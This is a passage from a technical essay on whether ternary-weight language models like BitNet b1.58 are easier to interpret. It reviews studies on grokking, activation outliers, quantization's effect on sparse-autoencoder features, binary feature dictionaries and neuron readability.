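Li's second reason is that low-bit networks still learn by gradient descent, so they are unlikely to learn a fundamentally different, discrete algorithm. The straight-through estimator does make their training similar to ordinary training, so they may move toward the same solutions as ordinary networks early on.

But gradient descent may not be why networks use Fourier methods for modular addition. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) got similar results without gradient descent, using kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They solved for each predictor exactly, measured which input directions affected its predictions most, rescaled the inputs to emphasise those directions, and solved again.

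The predictor fitted the training data perfectly in every round, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose rapidly to 100%. The researchers also give theoretical evidence that these machines use the same Fourier method as neural networks.

For modular addition, this supports Li's conclusion more than Li's reason for it. If very different learning procedures lead to Fourier methods, the task's wrap-around structure probably favours those methods, and discrete weights are unlikely to change that. This also makes modular addition a hard test for the premise. Bracket matching or addition with carried digits might be a fairer test because those tasks have less of the structure that favours Fourier methods.

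Gradient training can also find readable discrete networks for small problems. It found one for exclusive-or with eight hidden neurons but failed with two, although two are enough. This is another case in which training did not find a simple solution that the network could represent.

### Later tests

No one seems to have repeated Li's experiment on another task or with ternary embeddings. The closest later work on precision and grokking is *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026), which trains networks on addition modulo 113 using 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, all far more precise than ternary weights.

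There also seems to be no published circuit study of a natively trained ternary language model. The closest is a company blog post, Divinci AI's *When the Circuit Dissolves*, which argues that BitNet b1.58 2B4T lacks a four-stage circuit that its author reports in full-precision models. However, the post lists the circuit measurement for BitNet as pending, and its only results for this model are about the weights. The 64 strongest directions in a BitNet weight matrix account for about 11% of the matrix's total squared weight, compared with about 85% in the full-precision models.

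The post treats 11% as indistinguishable from the share for a random matrix, which it puts at 9%. For a random matrix with the dimensions of BitNet's MLP matrices, the standard formula gives only about 6%, so BitNet's weights appear to have some structure of this kind. Divinci AI later found similarly low shares in models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, so the pattern is not specific to ternary models. A low share doesn't show that a circuit is missing, because a circuit can use a few connections that contribute little to the total.

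Li suggested looking for induction heads, which are among the best-understood circuits in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers can detect one by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, then checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that came next the first time. BitNet b1.58 2B4T is public and small enough for this test. Finding induction heads in it would show that the circuit can form under ternary training. Comparing them with induction heads in a full-precision model would show whether the ternary version is easier to interpret.

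## Whether activations stay as hard to read

The sixth premise is that models are hard to interpret because of their weights rather than their activations. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary rather than ternary models. Researchers rounded these models' weights after training or described their activations with on-off values.

### What the activations look like

BitNet b1.58 2B4T scales each token's vector so that its largest value becomes 127, then rounds it to 8 bits before each ternary matrix. If the 2,560 inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest is typically about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. That leaves about 36 steps per standard deviation, so rounding changes the inputs very little.

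In many real language models, though, a few channels of the residual stream carry much larger values than the rest. Caples and Neuhaus note that mathematical theories of the transformer don't predict these outlier channels, because they treat all dimensions alike. Anthropic researchers had earlier ruled out several causes, leaving the hypothesis that Adam, a standard optimizer, produces the outliers by scaling its updates channel by channel. This work concerns ordinary models, but if the hypothesis is right, ternary models trained with Adam should have outliers too.

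Outliers make low-precision activations much harder to use. If one channel is at 50 standard deviations, 8-bit rounding has only about 2.5 steps per standard deviation. With 4-bit values from -7 to 7, each step would cover about seven standard deviations, so nearly all other channels would round to zero.

Ternary training doesn't seem to remove outliers, since two later Microsoft designs had to work around them to reach 4-bit activations. BitNet a4.8, from 2024, rounds the inputs of the attention and MLP blocks to 4 bits. Inside the blocks, where outliers cause more trouble, it sets many of the smaller values to zero and keeps the others at 8 bits, so each token uses only about 55% of the model's parameters.

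BitNet v2, from 2025, multiplies some vectors by a Hadamard matrix before rounding them. With four channels, this turns (8, 1, -1, 0) into (4, 3, 5, 4). The vector keeps its length, but its largest value falls from 8 to 5, so the rounding steps can be smaller. However, each new number combines all the original channels.

That mixing makes the ternary weights harder to read. BitNet v2 applies the Hadamard step before the matrix that carries the MLP neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, so a weight in that matrix no longer connects one neuron to one channel. To find the strength of that connection, an analyst must multiply a row of ternary weights by a column of the Hadamard matrix. With 6,912 neurons and the zero density of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, this gives a sum of about 4,000 terms, each +1 or -1. If the signs are effectively random, the sum is typically about 63 in magnitude, is exactly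 zero for fewer than 1% of connections, and can take hundreds of values, compared with three for a stored weight.

Coarse activations don't necessarily represent fewer features. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the activation vectors of Llama 3.2-1B, an ordinary model with 2,048 channels, can be approximately reconstructed from fewer than 700 bits each. Rounding each channel to 8 bits leaves room for 16,384 bits per vector, and rounding to 4 bits leaves room for 8,192. At these precisions, a model has little need to drop features or keep them further apart.

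### No feature study of a ternary language model

No one seems to have published a sparse autoencoder, a systematic probing study or a scholarly spectral analysis for a natively trained ternary language model. Divinci AI published spectral measurements on its company blog, but they cover weights, not activations. The closest evidence on activations comes from Li, who found that in tiny networks trained on modular addition, ternary neurons fitted a single frequency less well than full-precision ones. The ternary and full-precision networks weren't matched for loss, however.

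Such a study is technically feasible. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of numbers as input, and BitNet b1.58 2B4T produces one for every token, as an ordinary model does. The main difficulty is the lack of a matching full-precision model.

We have one theoretical reason to expect ternary activations to differ. In an ordinary transformer, we can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's outputs, so the architecture gives no set of axes a special role. A ternary model doesn't have this freedom, because a rotated ternary matrix is almost never ternary. Its channels are fixed axes. Training might line features up with them, or it might spread features over many channels, since ternary vectors leave ample room for overlapping directions. Researchers could test this by training sparse autoencoders on both kinds of model and comparing how many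 channels each feature uses.

### What rounding does to an ordinary model's features

Researchers have studied features in ordinary models after rounding. These studies show which features survive rounding, but not which ones ternary training would produce.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which already had sparse autoencoders, to between 8 and 4 bits. Duan ran the original and rounded versions of each model on the same text, passed their activations through the same autoencoder, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

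| Bits per weight | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: surviving features | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: surviving features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | -5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, most of the features that failed this test were degraded but not lost. None of Gemma's failed features had a correlation below 0.5 at 6 bits, but more than half did at 4 bits.

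Duan concludes that a model's features can change while it predicts text as well as before. The evidence is from Gemma, whose perplexity improved at 7 bits although almost a fifth of its features failed the test. But the unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with longer passages. Both are very high for a model of this quality, so something in the setup may have disturbed the model before any rounding. Pythia's perplexity rose at every step as it lost features.

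The share that survives also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with one of 0.95. Because the autoencoder stays fixed, the test can't distinguish a feature that has disappeared from one whose direction has moved. A new autoencoder trained on the rounded model might find a feature that has moved. The results therefore suggest that old feature dictionaries transfer poorly to rounded models, not that these models are harder to interpret.

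Weak features were the least likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of features in the quarter with the lowest peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Duan attributes this to rounding, which disturbs the activations so that only strong signals stand out. Removing the smallest 16–18% of weights, which gave a similar perplexity, affected largely the same features. Both methods therefore acted like noise, and neither made the features cleaner.

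Rounding an ordinary model straight to ternary weights should do much more damage than rounding it to 4 bits. Duan's 4-bit weights for Gemma had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. Applying the BitNet rule once to Gaussian weights gives about 0.89, or roughly five times the squared error. Few features would then remain detectable with the old autoencoder.

More careful rounding has milder effects. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of six ordinary models, using common rounding methods. Accuracy usually fell by 1–4%. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons never activated on the test data with both 4-bit and 16-bit weights.

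Coarser weights had no consistent effect on other measures. At 4 bits, the number of neurons with a large influence on predictions rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The number of neuron pairs with closely matching activations fell by 14% in Phi-2 and rose by 8% in Llama-2-7B. Most of these results cover only the first, middle and last layers. They are also counts, so they would not show whether individual neurons changed roles.

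### Why ordinary models fail at two bits

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit and 2-bit rounding. They rounded only the weights, using GPTQ, a common post-training method. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and asked the models to complete factual statements such as "The capital of France is".

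When the 4-bit model made a mistake, the right answer was usually still among its top few choices. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero and the right answer typically ranked in the thousands. A comparison of the MLP layers, on facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, tested whether this was a more severe form of the same problem. With 2-bit weights, over 30% of the gate sums had the opposite sign from those in the full-precision model. The most active 1% of neurons were also mostly different, with an overlap of only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MLP outputs had almost nothing in common with those of the full-precision model, whereas at 4 bits their cosine similarity was still about 0.8.

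Next, the researchers copied activations from the full-precision model into the rounded ones. In the 4-bit model, replacing the early-layer activations at the end of the subject's name restored many correct answers, so its later layers could still use the information. The same replacement didn't help the 2-bit model. Rounding only the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits was enough to reduce accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model knew.

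Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits and amplifying the most confident intermediate prediction corrected 75% of the 4-bit errors without retraining. Similar repairs failed at 2 bits, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that a 2-bit model needs its computation rebuilt, for instance by further training.

A rough calculation suggests that direct ternary rounding would cause a similar problem. If the gate sums are roughly Gaussian, rounded weights with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals would reverse the signs of about 15% of them (arccos(0.89)/π), even when the layer receives the correct inputs. Errors from earlier layers would add to this.

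BitNet b1.58 2B4T answers factual and mathematical questions well with ternary weights, which can take only three values, so the four values of a 2-bit weight are enough for a network to compute with. 2-bit rounding fails because it forces those values on a network that had learned to work with others. The failure therefore isn't evidence about how readable a natively trained ternary model is, but it matters more for converted models. If rounding destroys the original computation, further training may rebuild it differently, as Liu and colleagues hypothesised from how the weights moved. An analyst then can't assume that the original model's features are still there.

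### Discrete activations instead of discrete weights

Discreteness might help more in activations than in weights. Shi and colleagues compiled whole digit classifiers into decision diagrams, and only the activations had to be binary. On-off activations also leave less to explain, because a full account of a feature only has to cover when it is active. If the feature could have any strength from 0 to 5, the account would also have to cover how strongly it is active.

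Gao and colleagues tried replacing the activation of every node in a circuit from their weight-sparse transformers with one of two learned values, making the switch between the values gradually sharper during training. This often worked, and it generally worked better in larger models with the same number of non-zero weights. Making the weights sparser without changing the size of the model made the circuits smaller, but also harder to reduce to two values.

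One plausible reason is that a node with few connections has to carry more information in its activation value. In the circuit for counting brackets, one node has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Two on-off nodes could represent these levels, but they would need extra connections. Other nodes have activations that grow steadily through the text so that attention favours recent tokens, which an on-off node couldn't reproduce. The researchers still found some of these graded nodes understandable. All the weights were full precision, so we don't know whether ternary models follow the same pattern.

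Two other studies kept an ordinary model as it was and made its feature dictionary discrete. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* applied transcoders to SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. The researchers hoped to fix a problem with continuous features, whose meaning can change with how strongly they are active. One responded to documentation in Python code when strongly active, but to many unrelated contexts when weakly active. An on-off feature can't vary in this way because it has only one active level.

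The most frequent feature in the binary dictionaries was active on over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. This is why the binary dictionaries lost their advantage once the average gave more weight to frequent features. They did better on a test of how well a few features predict a known property of the text. In the published table, the basic binary version beat the continuous one in three of four layers, scoring 66.9 against 60.3 in layer 9, although the paper's text describes the binary version as worse before fine-tuning.

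The study also removed groups of features to see how much the model depended on them. Except for the most interpretable features, interpretability had almost no relation to how much removing the features affected the loss. A higher average interpretability score therefore doesn't mean that the model depends more on its interpretable features.

Cho and colleagues got a more favourable result with a binary autoencoder for Llama 3.2 models. In layer 11 of the 1-billion-parameter model, it found 4,140 features with at least some interpretability, compared with 2,684 for a standard sparse autoencoder, but its average score was lower, at 0.38 against 0.45. In layer 5, the standard autoencoder found more such features, 2,763 against 2,449.

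Cho and colleagues' method differs from that of the binary transcoders in ways that could explain this. They train with a penalty that discourages features from being active too often or switching on together, which targets the frequent features that caused trouble for the transcoders. Their scoring also favors a binary dictionary more. It counts any feature with a score above zero, gives frequent features no extra weight, and ranks activations by how unusual they are for that feature. A feature that is almost always on is therefore unlikely to lower the results.

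The binary autoencoder may also split one graded property into several on-off features. When Cho and colleagues let groups of four bits encode a single number, the reconstruction error fell by 40%, and the number of interpretable features dropped from 3,882 to 2,029, so some of the apparent gain probably comes from this splitting. From layer 5 to layer 14, the number of binary features grew while the standard autoencoder's fell. The researchers suggest that later layers contain more graded properties to split.

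A third approach makes the model's own variables discrete. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), each variable in a modified transformer takes one value from a fixed set of categories. Attention heads follow simple matching rules, such as having tokens with one value attend to tokens with another. Each component writes its result to a separate part of the residual stream, so two variables never share space. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that a person can read and debug. The method worked on small problems such as sorting, recognising matched brackets and labelling names in text.

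Transformer Programs are more readable partly because their activations are constrained to be discrete while the model learns the task. A binary dictionary has to describe activations from a model that was not restricted to on-off values, and anything it can't capture becomes an error or an extra feature. Keeping variables separate matters just as much, because a vector of +1s and -1s can still hold many overlapping features, so its individual numbers may have no clear meaning. Ternary weights require neither discrete activations nor separate variables, but models that require both have so far handled only small tasks.

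### How readable are ordinary neurons?

Hopes for ternary models usually start from the assumption that neurons in ordinary models are hopelessly mixed. Several studies from late 2026 dispute that.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A well-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes mainly to architectural flaws, made worse by weak tools. With later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

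Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in a language model have one main role. Each neuron has two poles, its positive activations and its negative ones. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion, finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. One neuron in the paper has a main role connected with Colorado and a rare second role connected with tornadoes.

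To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the others to zero. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, so an analyst of the largest model has far more to explain for each token. These results don't contradict the 90% estimate, because they measure how many neurons matter, not how many meanings each one has.

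Anthropic researchers also found neurons more readable than expected. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), Part 1 found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and that facts are spread over many neurons in an interpretable way. A neuron could still have different roles in different texts.

Part 2 tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training a new tool. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

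The researchers also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models to find hidden behaviours. The same comparison could help with ternary conversions. A converted model usually has the same layout as its original, so researchers could check whether each neuron kept its role.

If the 90% estimate holds widely, ternary weights have little room to make individual neurons clearer. Finding that most neurons in BitNet b1.58 2B4T have one main function would not show that ternary weights made them clearer, because the same might be true of an ordinary model. A real improvement could also be hard to detect, since researchers would need to classify about 1,350 neuron poles in each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 93%.

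They would also have to rule out other causes. Cammarata's image model became readable through changes in architecture, not coarser weights. If BitNet's neurons turned out to be clearer, the reason could be its squared ReLU, which outputs zero when the gate sum is negative, whereas the more common SwiGLU lets a small signal through.

Ternary weights might make it slightly easier to see which neurons matter for a token. A neuron's effect on the residual stream depends on its activation and on the length of the vector it writes. In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, that vector has about 1,480 non-zero entries of equal size. If the zeros are scattered at random, the lengths differ by only about 1% between neurons, so an analyst could rank neurons by activation after including the learned gains. But the lengths are easy to calculate in a full-precision model too.

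If single neurons are mostly readable, the main difficulty becomes understanding how they work together. That partly supports the sixth premise, because the connections between neurons are weights. But the number of connections is then a bigger obstacle than their precision. If BitNet b1.58 2B4T needed 30% of its neurons for each token, which is within the range found for Gemma 3, about 2,100 neurons would matter in each layer and 62,000 in the whole model. Each has about 4,440 connections to the residual stream, and knowing that they are all +1 or -1 doesn't reduce that number.
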